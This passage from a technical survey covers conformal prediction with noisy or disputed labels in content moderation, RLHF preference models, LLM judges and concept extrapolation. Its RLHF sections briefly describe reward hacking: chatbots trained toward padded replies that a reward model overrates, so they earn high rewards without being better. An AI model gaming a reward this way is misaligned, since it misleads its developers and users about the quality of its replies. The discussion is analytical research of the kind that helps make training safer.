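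In the general formula, R − W cannot be lower than −1, so clean coverage is at least the noisy coverage minus the share of wrong labels. An operator who knows that at most 5% of labels are wrong can therefore set the error level to 5% to guarantee at least 90% clean coverage. The 2022 version gives a similar correction, but it prints a plus sign where a minus sign is needed to lower the error level. The correction becomes useless as the noise grows. If 10% of labels may be wrong, a 90% guarantee requires an error level of zero, so every set contains every label.

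### Correcting the threshold with a noise model

A less wasteful correction uses knowledge of how labels go wrong. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) develops one for class-conditional calibration, where each label has its own threshold. The correction is based on the "coverage inflation factor". For the label "harmful" and a threshold t, this factor is the share of truly harmful prompts that score at most t, minus the share of prompts labelled harmful that score at most t. Without the correction, coverage among truly harmful prompts is at least 1−α plus the factor's expected value at the chosen threshold, and exceeds that by at most 1/(n+1), where n is the number of calibration prompts labelled harmful. The factor can be positive or negative, so label errors can raise or lower coverage.

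The effect can be large when harms are rare. Suppose again that 2% of prompts are harmful, and that 10% of all labels flip at random. Out of 10,000 prompts, 180 harmful ones keep the label "harmful" and 980 safe ones receive it by mistake, so only about 16% of the prompts labelled harmful are harmful. The threshold for "harmful" must still cover 90% of the prompts with that label. Even if it covers all of the harmful prompts, it must also put "harmful" in the sets of 88% of safe prompts. With a flip rate of only 1%, the figure is still 70%. Coverage among harmful prompts is more than adequate, but a moderator can learn almost nothing from the sets.

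Sesia and colleagues remove this excess by assuming that the chance of a labelling error depends on the true label but not on the prompt. The prompts labelled harmful and the prompts labelled safe are then each a mixture of randomly chosen truly harmful and truly safe prompts, in known proportions. We can use the two mixtures to solve for the score distributions of the truly harmful and truly safe prompts.

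In the example with a 10% flip rate, suppose a threshold admits the label "harmful" for 31% of the prompts labelled harmful and 20% of those labelled safe. The standard method would reject this threshold because 31% is far below the required 90%. But nearly all prompts labelled safe are safe, so the threshold admits "harmful" for about 20% of safe prompts. Safe prompts make up 84% of the prompts labelled harmful, so they account for 17 of the 31 percentage points. The other 14 points come from the truly harmful prompts, which make up 16% of the group, so the threshold covers about 90% of them.

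The algorithm estimates the inflation factor in this way at each calibration score and picks the lowest threshold whose corrected coverage reaches the target plus a margin for sampling error. The guarantee does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, the method gave smaller sets than standard calibration while keeping coverage at the target.

The margin matters most for rare labels. With 10,000 labelled prompts, about 1,160 carry the label "harmful", and the 31% in the example has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Dividing by the share of these prompts that are truly harmful, 16%, gives a standard error of about 9 points in the estimated coverage. This error grows if more labels are flipped or harmful prompts are rarer.

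The operator knows the noise rates exactly if the labels were randomised on purpose to protect privacy. Otherwise, the operator has to estimate them, for instance by having experts relabel a sample. Sesia and colleagues extend their guarantee to noise rates that are known only to lie within certain bounds, but this requires a larger margin. The assumption that errors do not depend on the prompt is harder to relax. If annotators catch all the open threats and miss the subtle ones, the prompts labelled harmful are the easier cases, and their scores don't show how the classifier handles the harmful prompts that annotators missed.

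A classifier for types of harm may have dozens of labels, and the safety margin of Sesia and colleagues grows with their number. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, removed this dependence for a simple kind of noise. With probability ε, an annotator's label is replaced by one drawn uniformly from all k labels, which may happen to be the correct one. The same reasoning as before gives

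noisy coverage = (1−ε) × clean coverage + ε × (average set size / k).

The last term is easy to estimate, because a random label has a 3% chance of falling in a set of three out of 100 labels, whatever the correct label is. The algorithm tries many thresholds, measures noisy coverage and average set size on the calibration data, and solves for clean coverage. Suppose there are 100 labels, ε is 0.1, and sets with 90% clean coverage hold 1.5 labels on average. The noisy coverage at that threshold is about 81%. Standard calibration would keep raising the threshold until the sets covered 90% of the noisy labels, including the random ones.

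The formula also works for two labels, where ε is twice the flip rate because half of the random replacements are correct. In the first example of this section, the sets held an average of 1.178 labels, and the formula again gives clean coverage of 0.978. An operator can therefore calculate clean coverage without any clean labels, but only if the flips are random and their rate is known.

For a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, Penso and colleagues add a margin of

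√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) × (1+ε)/(1−ε)

to the coverage target. With two labels, a flip rate of 10%, 1,000 calibration examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 7 percentage points. It falls to about 2 points with 10,000 examples. Penso and colleagues found the margin overcautious in their tests on medical and scenery images, where the method reached its target without it. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, extend this line of research to data in which labels may also be missing.

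### What a majority vote hides

All of these methods assume that each comment has a correct label. Some comments may not have one, because competent people disagree about them and would still disagree if we asked more people. Dataset builders often record the majority label in such cases. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects coverage.

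Consider a comment that seven of ten annotators call harmful and three call safe. A vote records it as "harmful", just like a comment that all ten call harmful. Conformal prediction with such labels guarantees coverage of the majority label, which Stutz and colleagues call voted coverage. Aggregated coverage instead counts the share of annotators whose label is in the set. The two measures give different results for this comment:

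| Prediction set | Voted coverage | Aggregated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| {harmful} | 100% | 70% |
| {safe} | 0% | 30% |
| {safe, harmful} | 100% | 100% |
| Empty | 0% | 0% |

If annotators split seven to three on every comment, a classifier that always picked the majority label could cover 100% of the majority-vote labels with one-label sets, but those sets would miss 30% of the annotators' individual judgements. The photograph experiment calibrated on one annotator's labels and tested on the majority label, so the calibration labels varied more than the test labels and coverage rose. Coverage falls in the opposite case, when calibration uses majority labels and testing uses individual judgements.

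### Drawing labels from the annotators

Monte Carlo conformal prediction, the method that Stutz and colleagues propose, puts the disagreement back into the calibration set.

1. Turn the annotations of each calibration comment into a probability for each label. These probabilities are called plausibilities. For the comment above, they are 0.7 for "harmful" and 0.3 for "safe".
2. Draw m labels for each comment at random with these probabilities. With m = 10, the comment gets about seven copies labelled harmful and three labelled safe.
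3. Compute the nonconformity score of every copy. With n comments, this gives mn scores.
4. Take the ⌈(1−α)m(n+1)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. With 99 comments, m = 10 and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest of 990 scores.
5. Build prediction sets for new comments with this threshold in the usual way.

Suppose the classifier gives the comment a score of 0.6 for "harmful", so the nonconformity scores are 0.4 for "harmful" and 0.6 for "safe". Calibration on the majority vote uses only the score of 0.4. The Monte Carlo method adds about three copies with a score of 0.6. If enough comments are split like this one, the threshold might rise from 0.45 to 0.65, and a similar new comment would get {safe, harmful} instead of {harmful}.

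When m = 1, each calibration comment has one label drawn from its annotators, and the new comment's label is drawn in the same way. The ordinary proof therefore applies, and aggregated coverage is at least 1−α. However, the threshold depends on which labels happen to be drawn. A larger m makes the threshold more stable but breaks exchangeability, because each calibration comment then appears m times and the new one only once.

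Stutz and colleagues recover a weaker guarantee by treating the m draws as m separate rounds. In each round, the rank of the new score among the calibration scores gives a p-value, which is α or lower with probability at most α. The algorithm leaves a label out of the set when the average of its m p-values is α or lower. These p-values are dependent because they come from the same comments, and the average of dependent p-values can be α or lower with probability up to 2α. The coverage guarantee for m of 2 or more is therefore 1−2α, so a 90% target guarantees only 80% coverage. In the experiments, average coverage stayed close to 1−α.

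A second version of the algorithm recovers most of the lost guarantee. It sets aside some calibration comments to estimate how the averaged p-values are distributed, then corrects for this distribution. Aggregated coverage is then at least (1−α)(1−δ), where δ is the allowed chance that the estimate is off by more than its margin. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 89.1%. The correction requires independent examples and leaves fewer of them for setting the threshold. With 1,000 comments set aside, it adds a margin of about 5 percentage points to each p-value, which makes the sets larger.

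The main experiment used 1,949 cases of skin conditions, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible diagnoses. For each case, several dermatologists each ranked the conditions they considered plausible. A condition received one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, with ties sharing the points. Dividing each condition's points by the total gave its plausibility.

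Stutz and colleagues chose a coverage target of 73%, close to the rate at which the classifier's top three predictions included the majority label. After calibration on majority labels, the sets reached the target for those labels, but their aggregated coverage was about 62%. Some sets left out serious conditions that dermatologists had listed, such as melanoma. Monte Carlo conformal prediction with m = 10 raised average aggregated coverage to 73% over 100 random splits of the data. The average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

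Moderation with two labels may benefit less, because aggregated coverage is an average over all comments and easy comments can make up for disputed ones. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 80% of comments and split seven to three on the rest. Sets that hold only the majority label then have an aggregated coverage of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 94%, which meets a 90% target. An operator who wants sets to reflect the disputes would need a target above 94%, or a method that predicts disagreement directly, like the moderation system of Villate-Castillo and colleagues.

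### Covering the whole distribution of opinions

A plausibility region is a set of possible distributions of annotator opinion, calibrated to contain the annotators' actual distribution with a chosen probability. Unlike a prediction set, it can distinguish a comment that splits the annotators evenly from one that splits them seven to three. It is a kind of credal set (a set of probability distributions over labels), used here to represent disagreement between people rather than a model's uncertainty.

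With two labels, a distribution of opinion is a single number, the share of annotators who call the comment harmful, so the region is an interval. It is built like the disagreement intervals of Villate-Castillo and colleagues. For the comment above, the share is 0.7 and the classifier's score is 0.6, so the distance is 0.1. If the 90th smallest of 99 such distances is 0.25, a new comment with a score of 0.6 gets the interval from 0.35 to 0.85. If seven of the new comment's ten annotators would call it harmful, the interval contains their share, 0.7.

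The ordinary proof applies in full, because each comment contributes one distance and the method uses no random draws. With more labels, the region contains every distribution whose distance from the classifier's output is at most the threshold. For three labels, the region is part of a triangle whose corners represent unanimous opinions.

Anything true of every distribution in the region is also true of the annotators' actual distribution, with at least the same 90% probability. If a platform removes comments that more than half of annotators would call harmful, an interval from 0.55 to 0.95 for that share supports removal. An interval from 0.35 to 0.85 includes values on both sides of one half, so a moderator should look at the comment. The share also distinguishes comments that a disagreement score does not. A comment that 30% of annotators call harmful and one that 70% call harmful both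 have a disagreement score of 0.6, but a platform would probably treat them differently.

Stutz and colleagues mention calibrating directly on plausibilities but prefer drawing labels from them, because they consider the resulting intervals hard to interpret and use. That objection is reasonable for 419 skin conditions, but when the only labels are "safe" and "harmful", an interval for one label's share is easy to read.

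The number of annotators limits how narrow the intervals can be. Suppose 70% of all potential annotators would call a comment harmful, and the classifier's score is 0.7. A panel of ten gives between five and nine votes for "harmful" about 92% of the time, and between six and eight only 70% of the time. Even a perfect classifier therefore needs an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 to cover the panel's vote share with 90% probability. Conversely, seven votes out of ten are compatible with a population share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Stutz and colleagues suggest resampling the annotations to account for this uncertainty when computing plausibilities.

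### Errors that all annotators share

Monte Carlo conformal prediction and plausibility regions are both designed to cover the annotators' opinions. Stutz and colleagues state explicitly that their sets cover the label that experts would give the case after their opinions were combined by the chosen method. They consider this the best one can hope for when nobody observes the true label.

Suppose ten annotators all label a comment safe because none of them recognises a coded slur in it. Its plausibility for "safe" is 1, so the Monte Carlo method draws ten copies with that label. A plausibility region counts as correct if it contains a harm share of zero. If the classifier learned from similar annotators, it will probably give the comment a low harm score, and the prediction set will be {safe}, which the calibration procedure records as a confident and successful prediction.

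Asking more annotators from the same pool would not help, since they would probably miss the slur too. Estimating the noise from disagreement between annotators would not help either, because they all agree on these comments. Every such comment with the set {safe} counts toward the reported coverage but not toward the clean coverage, by the general formula above. If these make up 3% of all comments, a reported coverage of 90% means a true coverage of 87%. An operator can measure the gap by having people who know the slur relabel a random sample of comments, which has to include comments that the original annotators unanimously called safe.

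## Prediction sets for human preference judgements

Chatbot developers often ask people which of two replies they prefer. A preference classifier learns to predict these choices, and developers use its predictions in place of human judgement to train a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Most preference classifiers give each reply a number, called its reward, and predict choices from the difference between two rewards. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model from 1952:

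P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the choices people made get as high a probability as possible. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward has no meaning on its own.

### When both replies stay in the set

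The possible labels are now "A" and "B", and a label's nonconformity score can again be one minus its probability. The set {A} predicts that a person will choose A. The set {A, B} does not predict which reply the person will choose, but it does not mean the replies are equally good. As with disputed comments, the guarantee covers the choice an annotator would record.

Suppose nine calibration pairs have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80. In the last two pairs, the person chose the reply that the classifier considered less likely. With α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60. Three new pairs then get these sets:

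| Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of A | Score for "A" | Score for "B" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | {A} |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | {A, B} |
| −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | {B} |

At this threshold, any pair whose rewards differ by less than about 0.4 gets both labels.

Sets for real preferences can be much less decisive. In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model on 1,200 pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection of human preferences, after calibrating on 500 other pairs. The model predicted 59.7% of the choices correctly. At a 90% coverage target, the sets contained the human choice in 89% of cases and held 1.66 labels on average, so about two thirds of them contained both replies. All the misses were among the sets with a single reply, and about a third of those sets were wrong.

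### Language models as judges

A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model which reply is better. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) constructs prediction sets for such judges. A pair's score is the probability that the judge gives to "A", minus 0.5. The set is {A} if the score is above a threshold λ, {B} if it is below −λ, and {A, B} otherwise. Calibration picks the smallest λ that allows no more misses than ordinary split conformal prediction would. With 99 calibration pairs and α = 0.1, the limit is nine misses. The guarantee concerns how often the set contains the reply that the human chose.

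The test data consist of 1,800 comparisons. Four language models each replied to the same 300 dialogues, and people compared every pair of replies to each dialogue. Because each dialogue supplies six comparisons, the data provide less information about new dialogues than 1,800 comparisons from separate dialogues would.

Cheng and colleagues also let several judges vote. Judges use different scales, so one may need a threshold of 0.05 where another needs 0.20. With a shared threshold, the first judge would almost always abstain. Their method finds a threshold for each judge, fixes the ratios between the thresholds, and then scales them together until the vote meets the error limit. On all three sources of dialogue, it selected a single reply more often than the other methods that stayed within the error limit.

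As printed, the algorithm uses the same calibration pairs for the ratios and the scaling. This breaks the proof because the voting rule is fitted to the calibration pairs but not to the new pair. Computing the ratios from separate data would fix this, though the effect of reusing the pairs is probably small with only a few judges.

Anyone who acts on a judge's verdicts needs to know how often the judge is wrong when it doesn't abstain. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) try to limit this error rate directly. Judges often favour the reply in a particular position, so they query the judge about each pair in both orders and average the probabilities. If the judge gives a 90% probability that reply A is better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%, and they treat the pair as uncertain.

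SCOPE accepts every verdict whose uncertainty is below a threshold. It chooses the highest threshold at which the number of errors among the accepted calibration verdicts, plus one, is at most α times the number accepted. With 100 accepted verdicts and α = 0.1, it allows up to nine errors. In tests on human preferences with a limit of 10%, between 9.7% and 9.9% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Badshah and colleagues removed ties from the data, but a judge in ordinary use will also encounter pairs that people consider equal.

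This limit can fail for exchangeable data, although the theorem behind SCOPE states that it always holds. Suppose a judge is wrong in 20% of cases, however certain it appears. In about a tenth of calibration sets, the ten most certain verdicts are all right, which is enough for the method to accept some verdicts at α = 0.1. Of the new verdicts it then accepts, 20% are wrong. The experiments avoided this problem because the judges' more certain verdicts were more likely to be right. Older methods add a confidence margin to protect against such luck, but Badshah and colleagues consider them too cautious because they reject many verdicts.

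Other judges rate one reply at a time. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts a conformal interval around the rating and uses its width as a measure of uncertainty. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports sets of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the coherence of summaries at a 90% target, coverage was 94.7%, but the average set contained three of the five ratings. A set such as {2, 3, 4} rules out only the lowest and highest ratings. At a 95% target, the average set contained 4.3 ratings.

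### Weighting pairs by the reliability of their answers

Three proposals from 2026 use conformal prediction to change how a chatbot learns from preferences. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to preference pairs whose answers look reliable. The main version samples several answers to each prompt from a language model. An answer gets a low nonconformity score if it recurs often and resembles the most frequent answer. The method uses 100 calibration examples to set two score thresholds, which define prediction sets for 50% and 80% coverage. Each pair's weight depends on which of these sets its answers belong to, and multiplies the pair's effect on training.

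Each set is guaranteed to contain a correct answer with the chosen probability. The guarantee doesn't cover the human choice between two answers or the weight. A model that keeps repeating the same mistake makes that mistake look reliable. Another problem with the weighting rule is that Chen and colleagues treat the set with higher coverage as more reliable, even though the 80% set contains everything in the 50% set plus answers that fit worse.

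The weights nevertheless improved the results in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and two training methods. The average gain over unweighted training was between 0.3 and 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. On summaries, GPT-4o, used as the judge, chose the weighted model's output over that of the ordinarily trained model in 56% to 64% of cases. Some of the training preferences came from GPT-4, so the gains may reflect biases that the two GPT models share.

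### Intervals around a reward

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model that predicts a range of quantiles for the rating a single reply would get. They set aside 20% of the training data to calibrate an interval that should contain the recorded rating with 90% probability. The guarantee therefore concerns a rating, such as a helpfulness score, rather than a choice between two replies. If two replies each have such an interval, both intervals contain the recorded ratings with probability at least 80%. That still doesn't guarantee which reply a person would choose, because people may not choose the reply they would rate higher.

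Pan and colleagues use the intervals in Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training method that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In their example, a padded reply gets a reward of 20, while a short and helpful one gets 8. The average of the four replies is 9, so training would discourage the helpful reply. To prevent this, they multiply each reply's influence by

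S / (S + N),

where N is the variance of the measurement noise implied by the width of the reply's interval, and S is the variance that remains in the group's rewards after subtracting the average noise. If S is 4, a reply with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

Pan and colleagues ranked test replies by uncertainty and measured prediction accuracy on the more certain half. On HelpSteer, their model explained 54.3% of the variance in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternative. On ratings of harm severity, the figures were 98.5% and 95.5%. They also claim in the abstract to reduce reward hacking, in which a chatbot finds replies that earn high rewards without being good. However, their reported experiments use only existing replies, and they leave broader tests of training to future work.

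### From observed choices to latent rewards

LatentCP-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, a reply's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained chatbot to its probability under a fixed reference model. Liu and colleagues change the training in four steps.

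1. Train a pilot model on some of the labelled pairs.
2. Use the other labelled pairs to calibrate prediction sets for human choices, with a low error level γ.
3. Convert each set into a range of possible reward differences, with a higher error level α.
4. Train the final model on new pairs without labels, assuming the least favourable reward difference in each range.

The HelpSteer2 experiments used γ = 0.04 and α = 0.30. With these values, the set {A} means that people choose A with a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, or 87%, which corresponds to a reward difference of at least 1.9. The final training pushes the model towards an 87% preference for A, whereas ordinary DPO would push it towards 100%. The set {A, B} allows any reward difference, so training pushes the model towards indifference between A and B.

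The guarantee for the third step follows from the sets' average miss rate: they miss the human choice in at most 4% of cases. If more than 30% of pairs had a miss probability above 13.3%, the average would exceed 4%, so at most 30% of pairs do. The true reward difference therefore lies in the range with probability at least 70%.

Nobody can observe this reward difference, so the guarantee requires a correct preference model as well as exchangeability. For example, the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Liu and colleagues quantify how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If the true choice probabilities differ from the model's by 4 percentage points on average, the bound on misses doubles from 30% to 60%.

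The ranges can also be far too wide. In a simulation with known rewards, they contained the true rewards in 97.5% of cases, although the guarantee was only 70%. In another simulation, the trained model improved with more unlabelled pairs, but because the ranges were too wide, it levelled off short of the best possible result, even with a million pairs.

On HelpSteer2, LatentCP-DPO predicted 59.7% of human choices, compared with 58.4% for ordinary DPO, and the prediction sets were nearly the same size. The benefit was clearer when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels. Between the fourth and eighth passes over the data, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. Its pessimism seems most useful against overfitting to noisy labels.

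### When training changes the replies

Calibration pairs contain replies written before RLHF. RLHF then trains the chatbot to write replies with higher rewards, so its new replies are no longer exchangeable with those in the calibration pairs. This shift is more dangerous than an ordinary change in what users ask, because training makes replies that the classifier scores highly more common, including those it scores too highly.

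Suppose the classifier overrates padded replies. Whenever it compares a padded reply with a plain one, the prediction set contains only the padded reply, but people choose the plain one. If such pairs make up 1% of the calibration data, overall coverage can still be 90%. If training raises their share to 50%, coverage falls to about 45%, although the classifier and the threshold have not changed.

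More preference data on the original replies may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even with unlimited data, a reward model that fits those replies as well as possible can still lead training to the wrong chatbot. This happens when the model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, because its best fit to the original replies then differs from its best fit to the new ones.

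*C-GRPO* (2026), which deals with mathematical tasks, bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. In the padded-replies example, this distance is 49 percentage points, so the bound guarantees about 41% coverage. The bound is useful only if training barely changes the replies.

Another approach is to reweight the calibration data towards the replies the new chatbot writes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) develops weights for cases where the choice of the new model depends on earlier data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) explains that weighting each example separately is not enough when training runs in rounds, because each round's model depends on data from earlier rounds and determines what data come next.

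Even correct weights can be impractical for long replies. If training makes each of a reply's 200 tokens (words or parts of words) 5% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times more probable. A few calibration replies may then carry almost all the weight. Replies the old chatbot never wrote get no weight, because they are not in the calibration data.

Training can also lower the reward of any reply whose reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives such a penalty. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², training should use μ − σ²/(2β), where β controls how closely the chatbot must stay to its original version. The penalty works only if σ² is large where the reward model is wrong. Several reward models can make the same mistake about a padded reply, and σ² is then small because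 they agree.

Pan and colleagues' intervals have the same weakness. Their coverage theorem assumes that replies written during training are exchangeable with the calibration data, but training makes this assumption false. The calibration does not guarantee a wide interval for a new kind of reply. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift during training may make the intervals unreliable, and propose recalibrating during training as future work.

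LatentCP-DPO avoids the problem during training because it uses a fixed collection of pairs that the chatbot didn't write. But its coverage guarantee applies to pairs like those in the collection, not to the finished chatbot's replies. A separate theorem bounds how far the finished chatbot falls short of the best one, but the bound grows when the collection contains little information about the replies a good chatbot would write. Liu and colleagues leave training on newly written replies to future work.

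A developer can restore the coverage guarantee for the classifier's sets by pausing training, having people compare replies from the current chatbot, and computing a new threshold from those comparisons. The guarantee then holds for this version of the chatbot, and each further round of training against the classifier requires a new batch of comparisons.

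## Two definitions of harm that fit the same calibration data

Recalibrating on a chatbot's latest replies works because people label those replies. Until they do, the operator has only the labels on older texts, and several definitions of harm may fit those labels perfectly. If these definitions imply different labels for a new kind of text, coverage on that text depends on which definition is right, and no calibration method can determine that from the old labels.

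### When features that went together come apart

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to tell cows from camels, or to tell green from yellow. Both ways of sorting give the right answer for every training photograph, but different answers for a cow on a beach.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, two AI safety researchers who use this example, work on what they call concept extrapolation. In the short primer *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), including Armstrong, define it as taking a concept, feature or goal from a narrow training context and extending it safely to a more general one. It addresses the problem of model splintering. They argue that human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of features that usually occur together, and that the old label no longer fits well when those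 features separate.

The main example is death. People used to define it as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and coincided with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Heart surgery then made it possible to stop a heart without causing either. A police system that still used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Most people now use brain death instead, and a technology for repairing brains would force another revision.

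Real classifiers have failed in the same way. Franklin and colleagues describe one that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Prediction sets calibrated on such X-rays would reach their target coverage but could miss most of the patients who had no drain yet and still needed a diagnosis.

### The injury rule and the hostility rule

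The same thing can happen with requests to a chatbot. A request is harmful under the injury rule if an answer would help someone cause injury, and under the hostility rule if its wording is hostile.

| Request | Injury rule | Hostility rule | In the labelled data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, asks for help hurting someone | harmful | harmful | yes |
| Polite, asks for harmless help | safe | safe | yes |
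| Polite, asks for help hurting someone | harmful | safe | no |
| Hostile, asks for harmless help | safe | harmful | no |

The labelled data could end up like this if the operator found harmful examples by searching old logs for abusive language. A developer might also get something close to the hostility rule by screening requests with a classifier trained on comments like the Wikipedia ones in Örnbratt's experiment. Annotators gave those comments labels such as "toxic" and "insult", which describe wording more than consequences.

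Let U be the region of requests that the two rules label differently. It contains the last two rows of the table. The examples below use polite requests for help hurting someone, because a classifier that follows the hostility rule lets them through.

### How many sets have to contain both labels

A short derivation gives the limit on what any method can achieve in U.

1. The training and calibration data contain the same requests with the same labels under both rules.
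2. A method computes a prediction set from these data, the new request and perhaps some random numbers. None of these depends on which rule is right, so the sets don't either.
3. Let c₁ be the share of sets in U that contain the correct label under the injury rule, and c₂ the share that contain the correct label under the hostility rule. These two labels are always different, so a set with one label counts towards only one of the shares. A set with both labels counts towards both, and an empty set towards neither.
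4. The two coverages therefore add up to the average set size:

c₁ + c₂ = 1 + P(both labels) − P(empty set) ≤ 1 + P(both labels).

5. If c₁ and c₂ are both at least 1−α, their sum is at least 2−2α, so

P(both labels) ≥ 1 − 2α.

At α = 0.1, at least 80% of the sets in U must contain both labels. At α = 0.05 the figure is 90%, and at α = 0.01 it is 98%. This table compares some ways to choose sets for requests in U, taking the polite ones as the example:

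| Sets in U | Coverage, injury rule | Coverage, hostility rule | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always {safe} | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always {harmful} | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| One label, by coin toss | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Both labels for 80%, {safe} for 10%, {harmful} for 10% | 90% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Always {safe, harmful} | 100% | 100% | 2 |

The fourth row shows that a method can reach the bound exactly, although only by choosing at random which requests get a single label.

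Vovk's theorem about coverage at every input gives the same minimum average of 1.8 labels. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) restates the theorem for any way of weighting the labels. The theorem applies to every possible distribution of the data, whereas the derivation above needs only two rules and holds for U as a whole.

The problem gets worse with more labels. Suppose a platform can allow, restrict or remove a post, and three policies that fit all the old data each prescribe a different action for a new kind of post. The three coverages again add up to the average set size, so the prediction sets for these posts must contain at least 2.7 of the three labels on average to reach 90% coverage under each policy.

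People sometimes ask politely for dangerous help, so a probability of exactly zero is an idealisation. If U makes up a share ε of the source of the labelled data, then n labelled examples, including those used for training, contain a request from U with probability at most nε. The required share of sets with both labels is then at least 1 − 2α − nε. With α = 0.1, 10,000 labelled examples and one such request in a million, that is 79%.

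The argument still holds if the classifier is a large language model that learned a great deal from other text, because what it learned is the same whichever rule the operator has in mind. Its predictions may follow the injury rule because that rule is closer to what people usually mean by harm. If the operator does mean that rule, coverage in U may be high, but calibration doesn't guarantee it.

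An operator can add information that the labelled examples lack by writing the injury rule into the model's instructions. Coverage in U then depends on how well the model applies those instructions to polite requests. The calibration set can't be used to measure this because it contains no such requests.

### A confident classifier returns one label

Split conformal prediction does not produce the required two-label sets by itself. Suppose the classifier has learned to judge tone, the threshold is 0.45, and a polite request for help hurting someone gets a harm score of 0.03. The nonconformity score is 0.03 for "safe" and 0.97 for "harmful", so the set is {safe}. If every polite request in U gets a similar harm score, coverage among them is 100% under the hostility rule and 0% under the injury rule.

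If a classifier's accuracy on familiar requests exceeds the target coverage, its threshold is usually below 0.5, so none of its sets contain both labels. The two coverages in U then add up to at most 100%, so at least one is 50% or lower. Higher accuracy on familiar requests can therefore make it harder for the sets to cover both rules' labels on unfamiliar ones.

Separate thresholds for each label don't solve the problem, because they come from the same calibration requests. More requests of the same kinds would make the thresholds more stable, but the derivation applies to any number of requests.

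If the classifier were uncertain about requests in U, the operator might notice. For example, with a score of 0.5 for each label and a threshold of 0.45, the prediction set would be empty, and the operator could refer the request to a person. But the coverage guarantee doesn't require the classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar requests.

The overall coverage figure hides much of the failure. If polite requests in U make up 5% of traffic and coverage elsewhere is 90%, then under the injury rule

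overall coverage = 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 0% = 85.5%.

Under the hostility rule, the same sets have 90.5% coverage overall. Even an operator who checks 200 recent requests against the injury rule might miss the difference, because the resulting coverage estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

The loss of coverage is easier to see among harmful requests. Suppose another 2% of traffic consists of hostile requests for help with hurting someone, and the sets cover 90% of those. Under the injury rule, 7% of all traffic is harmful, and the sets cover only 26% of those harmful requests.

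### Why repeated labelling does not reveal the problem

Random variation in labels is visible in the calibration data if several people label the same item. An operator can then estimate this variation and adjust the prediction sets, for example with Monte Carlo conformal prediction.

The two rules produce no such spread. If half of the annotators follow the injury rule and half follow the hostility rule, they still give the same label to every calibration request, so the recorded disagreement is zero, and asking more people would not change it. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from not knowing the right rule, whereas the split over an ambiguous comment is aleatoric, or random.

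One correctly labelled request from U would be enough to decide between the two rules. If U made up 1% of the source of the calibration data, a random sample of 99 requests would have a 37% chance of containing none from U, and a sample of 1,000 would almost always contain at least one.

However, a person would have to notice what the label implies. If 1% of the calibration requests come from U and all have high nonconformity scores, the 90% threshold rises only from the 90th percentile of the other requests' scores to about the 91st. The sets for requests in U will usually stay the same, because those requests fall within the allowed 10% of misses.

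The hard part is therefore thinking of the right alternative before it causes harm. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong says that getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is one of the bigger challenges, though people often expect him to work on choosing between them. An operator who has thought of the hostility rule can test it with a few polite requests. Some methods look for such rival rules by training models to disagree, but ordinary calibration does not.

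### Why assuming covariate shift does not help

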